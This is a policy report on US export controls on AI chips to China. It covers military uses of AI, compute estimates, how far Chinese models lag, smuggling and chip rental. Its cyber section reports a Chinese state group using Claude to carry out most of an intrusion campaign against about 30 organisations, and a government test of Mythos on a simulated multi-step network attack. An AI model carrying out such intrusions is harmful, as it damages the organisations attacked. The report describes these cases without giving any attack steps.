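CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined nearly 2,900 award notices for AI-related PLA contracts. State-owned companies still led, but newer civilian suppliers and some research institutions with no well-known defence ties also had a substantial role. CSET could not say whether the military-civil fusion policy had caused this, since private companies might have sought military business anyway.

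DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the tenders. McFaul and Bresnick report that in August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a system that used a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison. Other units wanted DeepSeek models to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or to produce propaganda. Military-civil fusion hardly matters for models like these, because DeepSeek publishes the weights and the PLA can download them and run the models on its own computers without the company's help.

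American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* argues that any export of advanced AI chips to China supports its military. This goes too far if it means that every chip does, since many will only be used to recommend videos or answer customers' questions. The argument is more persuasive as a warning that Washington cannot rely on a buyer's promise of civilian use. Time's *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China* recalls that Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union in 1946 after the Soviets promised to use them only in civilian aircraft. Soviet engineers copied the engine and put it in the MiG-15 fighter, which fought American aircraft in Korea.

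### How the US military uses frontier AI

The US military has moved beyond experimenting with AI models. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave military and civilian staff access to Google's Gemini. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and again in the war with Iran. According to the Washington Post, the military used Claude in that war with the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, to suggest and rank targets.

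The effect on operations is much less clear. The strikes on Iran covered more than 13,000 targets in 39 days, but that pace does not require frontier AI. In 2003, the US-led coalition attacked nearly 20,000 aim points in Iraq in about a month.

The best public figure for how many staff military AI can save comes from exercises. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reported that a US Army corps using Maven could match the work of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. The saving may not be as large in war. The corps achieved it mainly with computer vision and data-integration software, before Maven included frontier language models, so China could probably build something similar with the chips it has.

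The Pentagon has also had trouble keeping its suppliers. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) describes the consequences of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models. In July 2026 the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software for their weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them to disregard the order for now.

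### Cyber operations

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model throughout the dispute. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without it. Current and former officials also described tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, but the results are not public.

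The quality of the model may matter sooner in cyber operations than in any other military use. A better targeting model still needs sensors and missiles to be useful, but a model that finds a flaw in an enemy's software can often test it immediately, without anyone having to manufacture anything. One serious flaw may also give access to thousands of computers.

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Performance also improved as the institute allowed more computation, so an attacker would benefit from having plenty of chips as well as a good model. However, the simulated network lacked the active defenders that military networks usually have.

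If the United States had a much better AI model than China for even six months, the NSA could use the time to fix flaws in American computer systems and break into Chinese ones. This might matter in a war over Taiwan, because the Pentagon expects China to attack the computers that run American logistics. The advantage would shrink as China improved its models and both sides fixed the flaws in their systems.

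The PLA is interested in the same uses. According to McFaul and Bresnick, a unit in Anhui province requested a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, in March 2025. The range had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

But Chinese hackers do not necessarily need a Chinese model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers succeeded in only a few cases, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. Chip controls could not have prevented this. Preventing it requires restrictions on who can use the models, like those the US government placed on Mythos 5 in 2026. China had also got into American infrastructure before such models existed, in the Volt Typhoon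 campaign.

### Can controls starve a military that needs few chips?

The main objection to the military case for the controls is that armed forces need only a small share of a country's compute, and a government can make sure they get it. Bresnick cites a report that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. Even if these were China's only AI chips and the PLA received only 1 per cent of them, it would have 7,500.

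If each of the PLA's 7,500 chips could serve ten users at once, the PLA could support 75,000 people or AI agents. It could also train its own models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. If a Huawei chip did half as much useful work as an H800, the PLA's 7,500 chips could repeat that training in about 31 days.

If tighter controls on chipmaking equipment cut the total by 90 per cent, to 75,000, the PLA could keep its 7,500 chips by taking 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Civilian companies would suffer badly, but the military would lose none of its chips. The objection is therefore correct for any military need that is small and fixed.

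This argument is weaker if the PLA wants to use AI everywhere. The PLA has about two million active personnel, and serving 500,000 users or agents at once would take 50,000 chips under the same assumptions. That is less than 7 per cent of the larger stock but two-thirds of the smaller one. With the smaller stock, Chinese leaders would face a real choice between military and civilian uses.

The objection also fails for training frontier models. Training a model with 30 times the computation used for DeepSeek-V3 would occupy the PLA's 7,500 chips for about two and a half years, and the model would be badly out of date by the end. All 750,000 chips could train it in just over nine days, if they worked together without losing efficiency. No military could set aside a share that large for long, so the PLA will probably have to rely on civilian companies for its best models.

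### Controls aimed at the civilian frontier

This is why supporters of the controls reject the small-share objection. Allen compared AI with electricity and computers, which armed forces now use in almost everything. He described the October 2022 rules as an attempt to cut off the whole Chinese AI and supercomputing industry from high-end chips, to limit the military AI it would produce. On this view, the controls can leave the PLA worse off even if it gets all the chips it wants, because the models it runs on them are worse.

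Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, added that private companies carry out far more of the AI race than they did of the space race. Five American companies were expected to spend over $450 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Allen considers computing power the largest US advantage over China. He thinks the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been in China without the controls. In December 2026, he was still warning in an NPR (National Public Radio) interview that American chips could help China threaten US military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*).

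The procurement records support part of this argument. PLA units ask for models from China's leading civilian developers, and those developers trained many of these models on American chips. But the records do not show that a better model would have made the resulting military systems much better. Translation and document searches, for example, may already work well enough with a year-old model.

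Chinese developers can also learn from American models without having as many chips, by training their own models on the American models' answers, a technique called distillation. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that the Pentagon's systems are built on frontier models that companies have released to the public, so rivals can copy some of their abilities without breaking into a military network. Reuters reported in 2024 that PLA researchers had directly adapted Meta's Llama, an open American model, for military intelligence work.

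Military benefits would also take time to appear, because a new targeting system or drone swarm has to go through testing, production and training. Cyber operations may be an exception. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, said in December 2024 that new controls would not stop technologies on track for 2027. She thought the controls were probably aimed at capabilities that would be ready around 2035. Bresnick therefore calls the controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time.

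The Pentagon would still have to use that time. Allen gives the example of stealth aircraft, which owe much to work that the Soviet physicist Petr Ufimtsev published in 1962. An English translation did not appear until 1971, but the United States had stealth aircraft in service a decade later, and the Soviet Union never fielded any.

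## How large is the computing gap, and how much of it comes from the controls?

The United States has roughly 7 to 14 times as much AI compute as China, depending on what analysts count. Without the controls the ratio might have been nearer 3 to 1, though any such figure is partly guesswork. Part of the gap exists because American companies have spent far more on data centres and Beijing has held back purchases of American chips. The gap in AI models is much smaller, with the best Chinese ones roughly four to nine months behind the best public American ones.

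### Measuring compute

The simplest measure of a chip is its arithmetic performance, the number of calculations it can do each second. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the processor, matters most when a trained model is answering users, because the chip must read the model's weights repeatedly to generate each answer. A country's total computing power also depends on how many chips it makes or buys each year and how many it already has.

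Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same arithmetic performance. The research group Epoch AI (2026) did this for Nvidia's and Huawei's expected output in 2026. By its median estimates, Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips and Huawei 1.5 million, so Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many. The average Nvidia chip is also about 6.6 times as powerful. The two gaps multiply:

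3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

In total, Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei 880,000, or less than 4 per cent as much. Huawei publishes few production figures, so Epoch inferred its output largely from supplies of memory. At the extremes of Epoch's range, Huawei would produce at most 6 per cent as much as Nvidia.

Each country has other suppliers too. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year. China's other designers, such as Cambricon, are smaller than Huawei.

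### Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips

The table compares Nvidia's B300 with the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's newest chip with the faster memory. The figures come from Epoch AI, which had to assume a price for the Huawei chip.

| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second, with 4-bit numbers | 13.5 quadrillion | 2 quadrillion | 6.8 |
| Memory bandwidth, per second | 8 terabytes | 4 terabytes | 2 |
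| Price | About $40,000 | About $20,000 | 2 |

Per dollar, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic as the Huawei chip, but the two may offer the same memory bandwidth. This makes the Huawei chip more competitive for running models than for training them.

The Ascend 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which puts Huawei about four years behind. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. The 970 would come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Epoch expects the gap between the companies' best chips to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. The gap may be smaller or come later, since Nvidia's next top chip, the Rubin Ultra, could arrive late and with a lower specification. For 2028, Epoch gives a range of 9 to 18 times.

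Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 older Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put the Huawei system's arithmetic performance at almost double that of Nvidia's, although each Huawei chip was only a third as powerful. Larger systems help a company train a big model, but they don't increase China's total computing power, because each one uses five times as many scarce chips as Nvidia's system.

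Software widens the gap in practice. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Ascend chips reportedly did some of the training for DeepSeek's later V4 model. But *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) points out that "training" covers several stages, and Huawei did not specify which one used its chips.

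### Why Huawei cannot simply make more chips

Huawei's output has grown quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put it at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The 1.5 million expected for 2026 would be nearly triple the 2024 figure. Yield and memory limit how much further output can grow.

SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older ones. This takes longer and risks a lower yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips.

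Defects lower the yield of large pieces of silicon most, because each piece is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work, but at the same defect rate only 12 per cent of pieces measuring 800 square millimetres would. This probably explains why Huawei cut the two main pieces of silicon in its AI chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each. At that defect rate, the cut would roughly double the yield, from about 18 to 35 per cent. But it also left the Ascend 950 with lower arithmetic performance than the 910C.

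High-bandwidth memory is currently an even tighter limit. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled later. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei could make only the chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times as large as Huawei's instead of 26 times.

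### National totals

Estimates for whole countries vary more, because analysts count different things. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, used customs records and figures for Chinese production to trace where the compute added since 2022 went. For *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch assigned chips to their owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected the number of chips from SemiAnalysis data. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank whose figures Feith cites, estimated new production as the equivalent number of Nvidia B300 chips.

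| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China | US ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of chips, end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 |
| Epoch AI, by location | Compute added since 2022 | 72% of world total | About 10% | 7 |
| Epoch AI, by owner | Compute owned, end of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies only) | Just over 5% | About 14 |
| IFP | Production in 2026, in B300-equivalents | 6.89 million | 62,000–160,000 (Huawei only) | 43–111 |

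The CSIS ratio is low because it counts all chips equally. The Chinese total includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and an H20 does only about 15 per cent as much arithmetic as an H100. Some of those chips may never have arrived, since Washington banned H20 sales for part of 2025. The IFP ratio is high because it covers a single year's production and leaves out the chips China imports. The two Epoch estimates are the best guide to the compute each country has.

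The estimates differ partly because the count by owner leaves out smuggled chips. That count put Chinese holdings at 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to the newsletter chipbriefing (2026). Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips would add 660,000. Neither figure includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even without smuggled chips, China's compute grew nearly fivefold in two years, but its share of the world total fell because the rest of the world added chips faster.

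All these estimates could miss compute that China hides. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their Chinese figures as lower bounds for this reason. Satellite images provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on images and company disclosures. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 alone has about as much compute as Chinese companies owned in total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

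### American spending and Beijing's own limits

American technology companies have spent more than $865 billion on AI infrastructure since 2022, while Chinese companies have spent roughly $67 billion, according to Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?*. The Chinese figure may be too low, because state telecoms companies and many smaller firms also build AI infrastructure. Still, the ratio of about 13 to 1 is close to the gap in compute by owner, which is consistent with spending explaining the whole gap but doesn't prove it.

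But the controls also affect spending, because a Chinese company that cannot buy the chips it wants has less reason to build data centres for them. Spending has risen now that Huawei can supply more chips. Bernstein Research expected Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba to invest $111 billion in data centres and other AI projects in 2026. Some of the difference in spending would exist even without the controls, though. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so investors have less reason to pay for a comparable build-up.

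Beijing's own policy is a third cause. According to IFP, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, after Washington agreed to license the chip, and then reportedly stopped while it waited for Chinese import approvals. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so that batch would have more than a quarter of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. Nvidia said later in March that it had secured approvals, but Feith testified that China had received no H200s as of April. He suggested that some officials wanted to make Chinese developers use Huawei chips, while others might be holding out for better American ones.

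Bernstein's analysts predicted that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that they too cited both US restrictions and China's push to meet up to 80 per cent of demand from domestic sources. That push is partly a response to the controls, however. China might have worried less about depending on American chips if it had never lost access to them.

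### What China might have had without the controls

China's earlier share of the market offers one way to estimate how much of the gap comes from the controls. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and the other destinations affected by that year's new rules had consistently provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China had received 20 per cent of the compute added since 2022, instead of about 10 per cent, and every other country had received proportionally less, the US share would be 64 per cent instead of 72. The computing gap would then be 3.2 to 1 instead of 7.2 to 1. It would be 4.5 to 1 with a Chinese share of 15 per cent, and 2.4 to 1 with a share of 25 per cent.

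China's real share could have fallen outside that range. Chinese companies might not have kept pace with the American spending boom that followed ChatGPT, and long before 2022 Beijing wanted to replace foreign chips. This would have made the gap larger than calculated.

The main reason to expect a smaller gap is that the calculation ignores what China could have manufactured. Huawei ordered its processors from TSMC until a US rule cut it off in 2020. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has also kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019. Without such restrictions, Huawei could have used the same TSMC processes as Nvidia, with about twice the transistor density it has now, and bought as much foreign memory as suppliers would sell. IFP says Chinese companies can't make AI chips at scale because of the controls on chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI similarly attributes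 much of Huawei's disadvantage to export controls, which limit the quality and number of its chips.

The controls' effect on what China can legally buy is easier to measure. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* a performance gap of 23.6 times between the Nvidia chips that the rules withheld and those they allowed. The recent loosening would shrink the gap to 3.54 times. Washington can therefore quickly change the quality of the chips China can buy. The quantity could matter just as much. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029.

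### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch reports that Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of 7 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

An exact lag is hard to measure because new models arrive at irregular intervals. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025, just below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, which had come out five months earlier. By mid-December no Chinese model in Epoch's data had reached o3's score, so the lag behind that model had grown to eight months without any change in the scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines fitted to each country's models, which makes the result depend less on release dates.

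The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used this approach when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran V4 on nine sets of tasks, two of them not public, in five fields and found that it was about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked comparable to American models only two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, as CFR noted in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

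Three months later the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as the end of an American lead previously estimated at 6 to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, estimating that the model was at least four months behind and more likely six.

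Kimi K3 was also much better at some tasks than others. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found it well below the newest American models at cyber tasks. A lead in models probably has the most immediate military value in this field, so a general index could understate the American advantage that matters most in a war.

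Some headlines express the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gave 2.7 per cent, citing Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent. These numbers can make the gap look smaller than it is, because the best models all score close to the maximum on easier tests. In CAISI's evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent on a set of science questions, but on difficult cyber tasks they scored 71 and 32 per cent. CAISI's overall ratings imply that if DeepSeek V4 solves half of the tasks at a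 given difficulty, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of them.

The lag has probably shrunk since 2022. The German broadcaster DW (2026) described a fall from as much as five years to a few months, though the higher figure is much larger than anything in Epoch's data. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the leading open models are Chinese. The trend may not last, as Ahmed (2026) reported in November in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. Mowshowitz warned that each month now brings more progress than before, so a shorter lag can still mean an equal or larger difference in ability.

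### What Chinese developers say about compute

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. Feith cites similar complaints from Tencent and others as evidence that the controls work.

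Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse weak results or win government support, but their engineers have reported the same problem in technical papers. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Mowshowitz's view of Kimi K3 is also consistent with a shortage. He thought it was further behind in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, than in the later stages, which have traditionally needed less compute.

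### Why the models are closer than the chips

A country with much less compute than another may be only a year or two behind, because the world's AI developers add compute so quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it takes about two years to grow sevenfold, the size of the compute gap (ln 7 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.1).

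Better methods shorten the lag further by getting more out of the same chips. Published estimates suggest they make a given amount of compute three to six times as useful each year. If Chinese developers adopt new methods as soon as American developers do, a sevenfold gap amounts to a lag of only about 9 to 12 months (ln 7 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.72 years, and ln 7 ÷ ln 7.5 ≈ 0.97 years). This is only slightly longer than the lag Epoch and CAISI measured.

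Chinese developers can adopt many methods quickly because researchers in both countries publish them. The developers have also worked hard on efficiency. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 16 times as much computation as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which was released three months later. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven sets of tasks.

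Distillation also helps, because a developer that trains on an American model's answers benefits from the compute that went into that model. Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was partly distilled, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain its uneven results. A model trained this way may do well on the kinds of questions its developers asked the American model and worse on others. If American companies block distillation, the lag could grow even if the computing gap stays the same.

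National totals also exaggerate the advantage of any one American developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that most AI compute does not go to the leading laboratories. Much of it runs other companies' services, and several American developers compete for the rest. CSIS therefore argues that the important question is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to keep up. It thought China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, but would struggle once a single model needed millions.

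Finally, comparisons like CAISI's include only models that the public can use. American companies have stronger models that they have not released or offer only to selected customers, so China's real lag is probably longer than these comparisons show. CFR thinks the lag may also be growing, because American developers use their newest models to build the next ones. Chinese companies could be withholding strong models too, but they have less compute to train them and, as challengers, more to gain from releasing them.

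The computing gap shows more clearly in how much each country can use its models. With seven times as much compute, the United States could run about seven times as many copies at once if both countries' models needed the same compute per copy. The ratio could be smaller in practice, because Huawei's chips compare better with US chips on memory bandwidth than on processing power, and Chinese models often need little compute to run.

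## How long can the controls hold the gap open?

The controls can probably keep the United States several times ahead of China in compute until at least 2028, because China cannot yet make the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Their effect on the gap in AI models is much smaller. A rough calculation suggests the controls have put Chinese developers about four months further behind than they would otherwise be, with a plausible range of 2 to 11 months.

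### From a ratio to a time lag

The calculation uses effective compute, which is processing power adjusted for the quality of a developer's methods. A developer that learns to get the same result from half as many chips has doubled its effective compute. Suppose the United States has k times as much effective compute as China, and both countries' totals grow by a factor of g each year. China reaches today's American level after t years, when its own total has grown k-fold:

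gᵗ = k

t = ln k ÷ ln g

If k is 5 and only hardware improves, by a factor of 3 a year, the lag is about 18 months. If better methods also make each chip six times as useful every year, g rises from 3 to 18 and the lag falls to about 7 months.

The table applies the formula to the ratios in the previous section. It uses hardware growth of 2.5 a year, Epoch AI's recent estimate.

| Computing gap | Lag if only hardware improves (g = 2.5) | Lag if methods also improve sixfold (g = 15) |
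|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (rough estimate without the controls) | 15 months | 5 months |
| 7.2 (compute by location) | 26 months | 9 months |
| 14 (compute by owner) | 35 months | 12 months |
| 26 (Nvidia's output against Huawei's) | 43 months | 14 months |

The four-month estimate is the difference between the first two rows of the last column. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of the gap adds the same amount of time to the lag, about three months when g is 15. Even a very large gap therefore gives a fairly short lag.

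The formula rests on several assumptions:

- A model's ability depends mainly on effective compute.
- Both countries' effective compute grows at the same rate.
- Chinese developers learn new methods as soon as American ones do.
- National totals are a fair guide to what the leading developers can use.

The result for a 7.2-fold gap is close to the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured, but that could be because errors in the assumptions cancel out.

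A constant lag could last indefinitely, because the gap closes only if China's compute grows faster than America's. If China's compute grows by a factor of h a year and America's by a factor of g, a k-fold gap closes in ln k ÷ ln (h ÷ g) years. For example, a 7.2-fold gap would close in about four years if China's growth rose from its recent 2.2-fold a year to fourfold while America's stayed at 2.5-fold.

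### How fast do methods improve?

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. To estimate how much extra compute raises ability, they compared larger and smaller models from the same family, which share training methods and data. They then attributed the progress that extra compute could not explain to better methods.

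The central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. But the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, because results differed widely across the three model families used. At those extremes, a 7.2-fold gap would mean a lag of 26 months or 5 months, of which the controls would account for 11 months or 2 months.

Progress may be faster for developers who are catching up, since they can copy what works. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates their algorithmic progress at 16- to 60-fold a year. That rate would reduce the lag to between five and six months, slightly less than the measured average.

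Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also stressed methods in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that most of the recent gains in ability had come from algorithmic progress, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. About 30,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could perform that many operations in a little over three months. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned almost 40 times as much compute as those chips provide. A chip shortage would therefore not stop a Chinese developer that knew how to train such a model from doing so.

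Developing better methods also takes chips. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) similarly treat investment in compute as a cause of better methods. If they are right, a chip shortage not only limits the size of Chinese models but also slows Chinese research, unless Chinese developers can copy American discoveries.

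Copying may be getting harder. In November 2026 the research group METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, and Ahmed lists these efforts among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. If Chinese methods trailed American ones by six months, the formula would add about four months to the lag, so secrecy could matter as much as the chip controls have so far.

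### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of China's compute. Epoch's 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and press investigations and adjusted for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The results are fairly close, but they rely partly on the same reports. The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch's median assumption was 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

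Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap is larger than the usual disagreements between countries' trade figures.

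The publicly alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up nearly 90 per cent of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the indictment, they allege that $510 million worth reached China, but they appear to believe the true figure is much higher.

The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

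An independent count would be more convincing than Nvidia's, because Nvidia sold the chips. On 8 December 2026, CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* reported that the head of a Chinese electronics company that worked with Megaspeed had been indicted. No court has tested the charge, and it does not prove that the missing chips went to China.

Nvidia has changed its position on whether its chips are being smuggled. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), he added that he did not believe Nvidia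 had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Smuggling has weakened the controls but not defeated them. At Epoch's median estimate, smuggling would increase the compute that Chinese companies own by 57 per cent, which shortens the lag by about two months if g is 15. Without smuggling, the controls might have delayed Chinese developers by five or six months instead of four.

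### Renting chips abroad

Before November 2026, Chinese developers could generally rent American chips abroad legally, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Megaspeed rented chips in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI compute. Without them, the gap would nearly double and the lag would grow by about three months.

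The potential supply of rented compute is much larger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies around the world could rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Other customers use much of this capacity, so 9 million is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could rent. They owned 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

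A chip rented abroad is less useful to the PLA than one in China. The foreign operator could cut off access in a crisis, and Chinese officers would be reluctant to run secret targeting software in a Malaysian data centre. But a civilian company can train a model abroad and bring the weights home, where the PLA could use them for years.

Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, called such access "unacceptable" at the December hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule requires licences for large rentals, but it is too early to tell how much access Chinese companies will lose or whether they will find enough smaller suppliers.

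### What can Chinese chipmakers do?

Smuggling and renting depend on foreign chips, so to close the gap permanently, China would have to make good chips itself in large numbers. Chinese companies are much closer to managing some steps of production than others.

| Step | What Chinese companies have shown | What remains planned or unproven |
|---|---|---|
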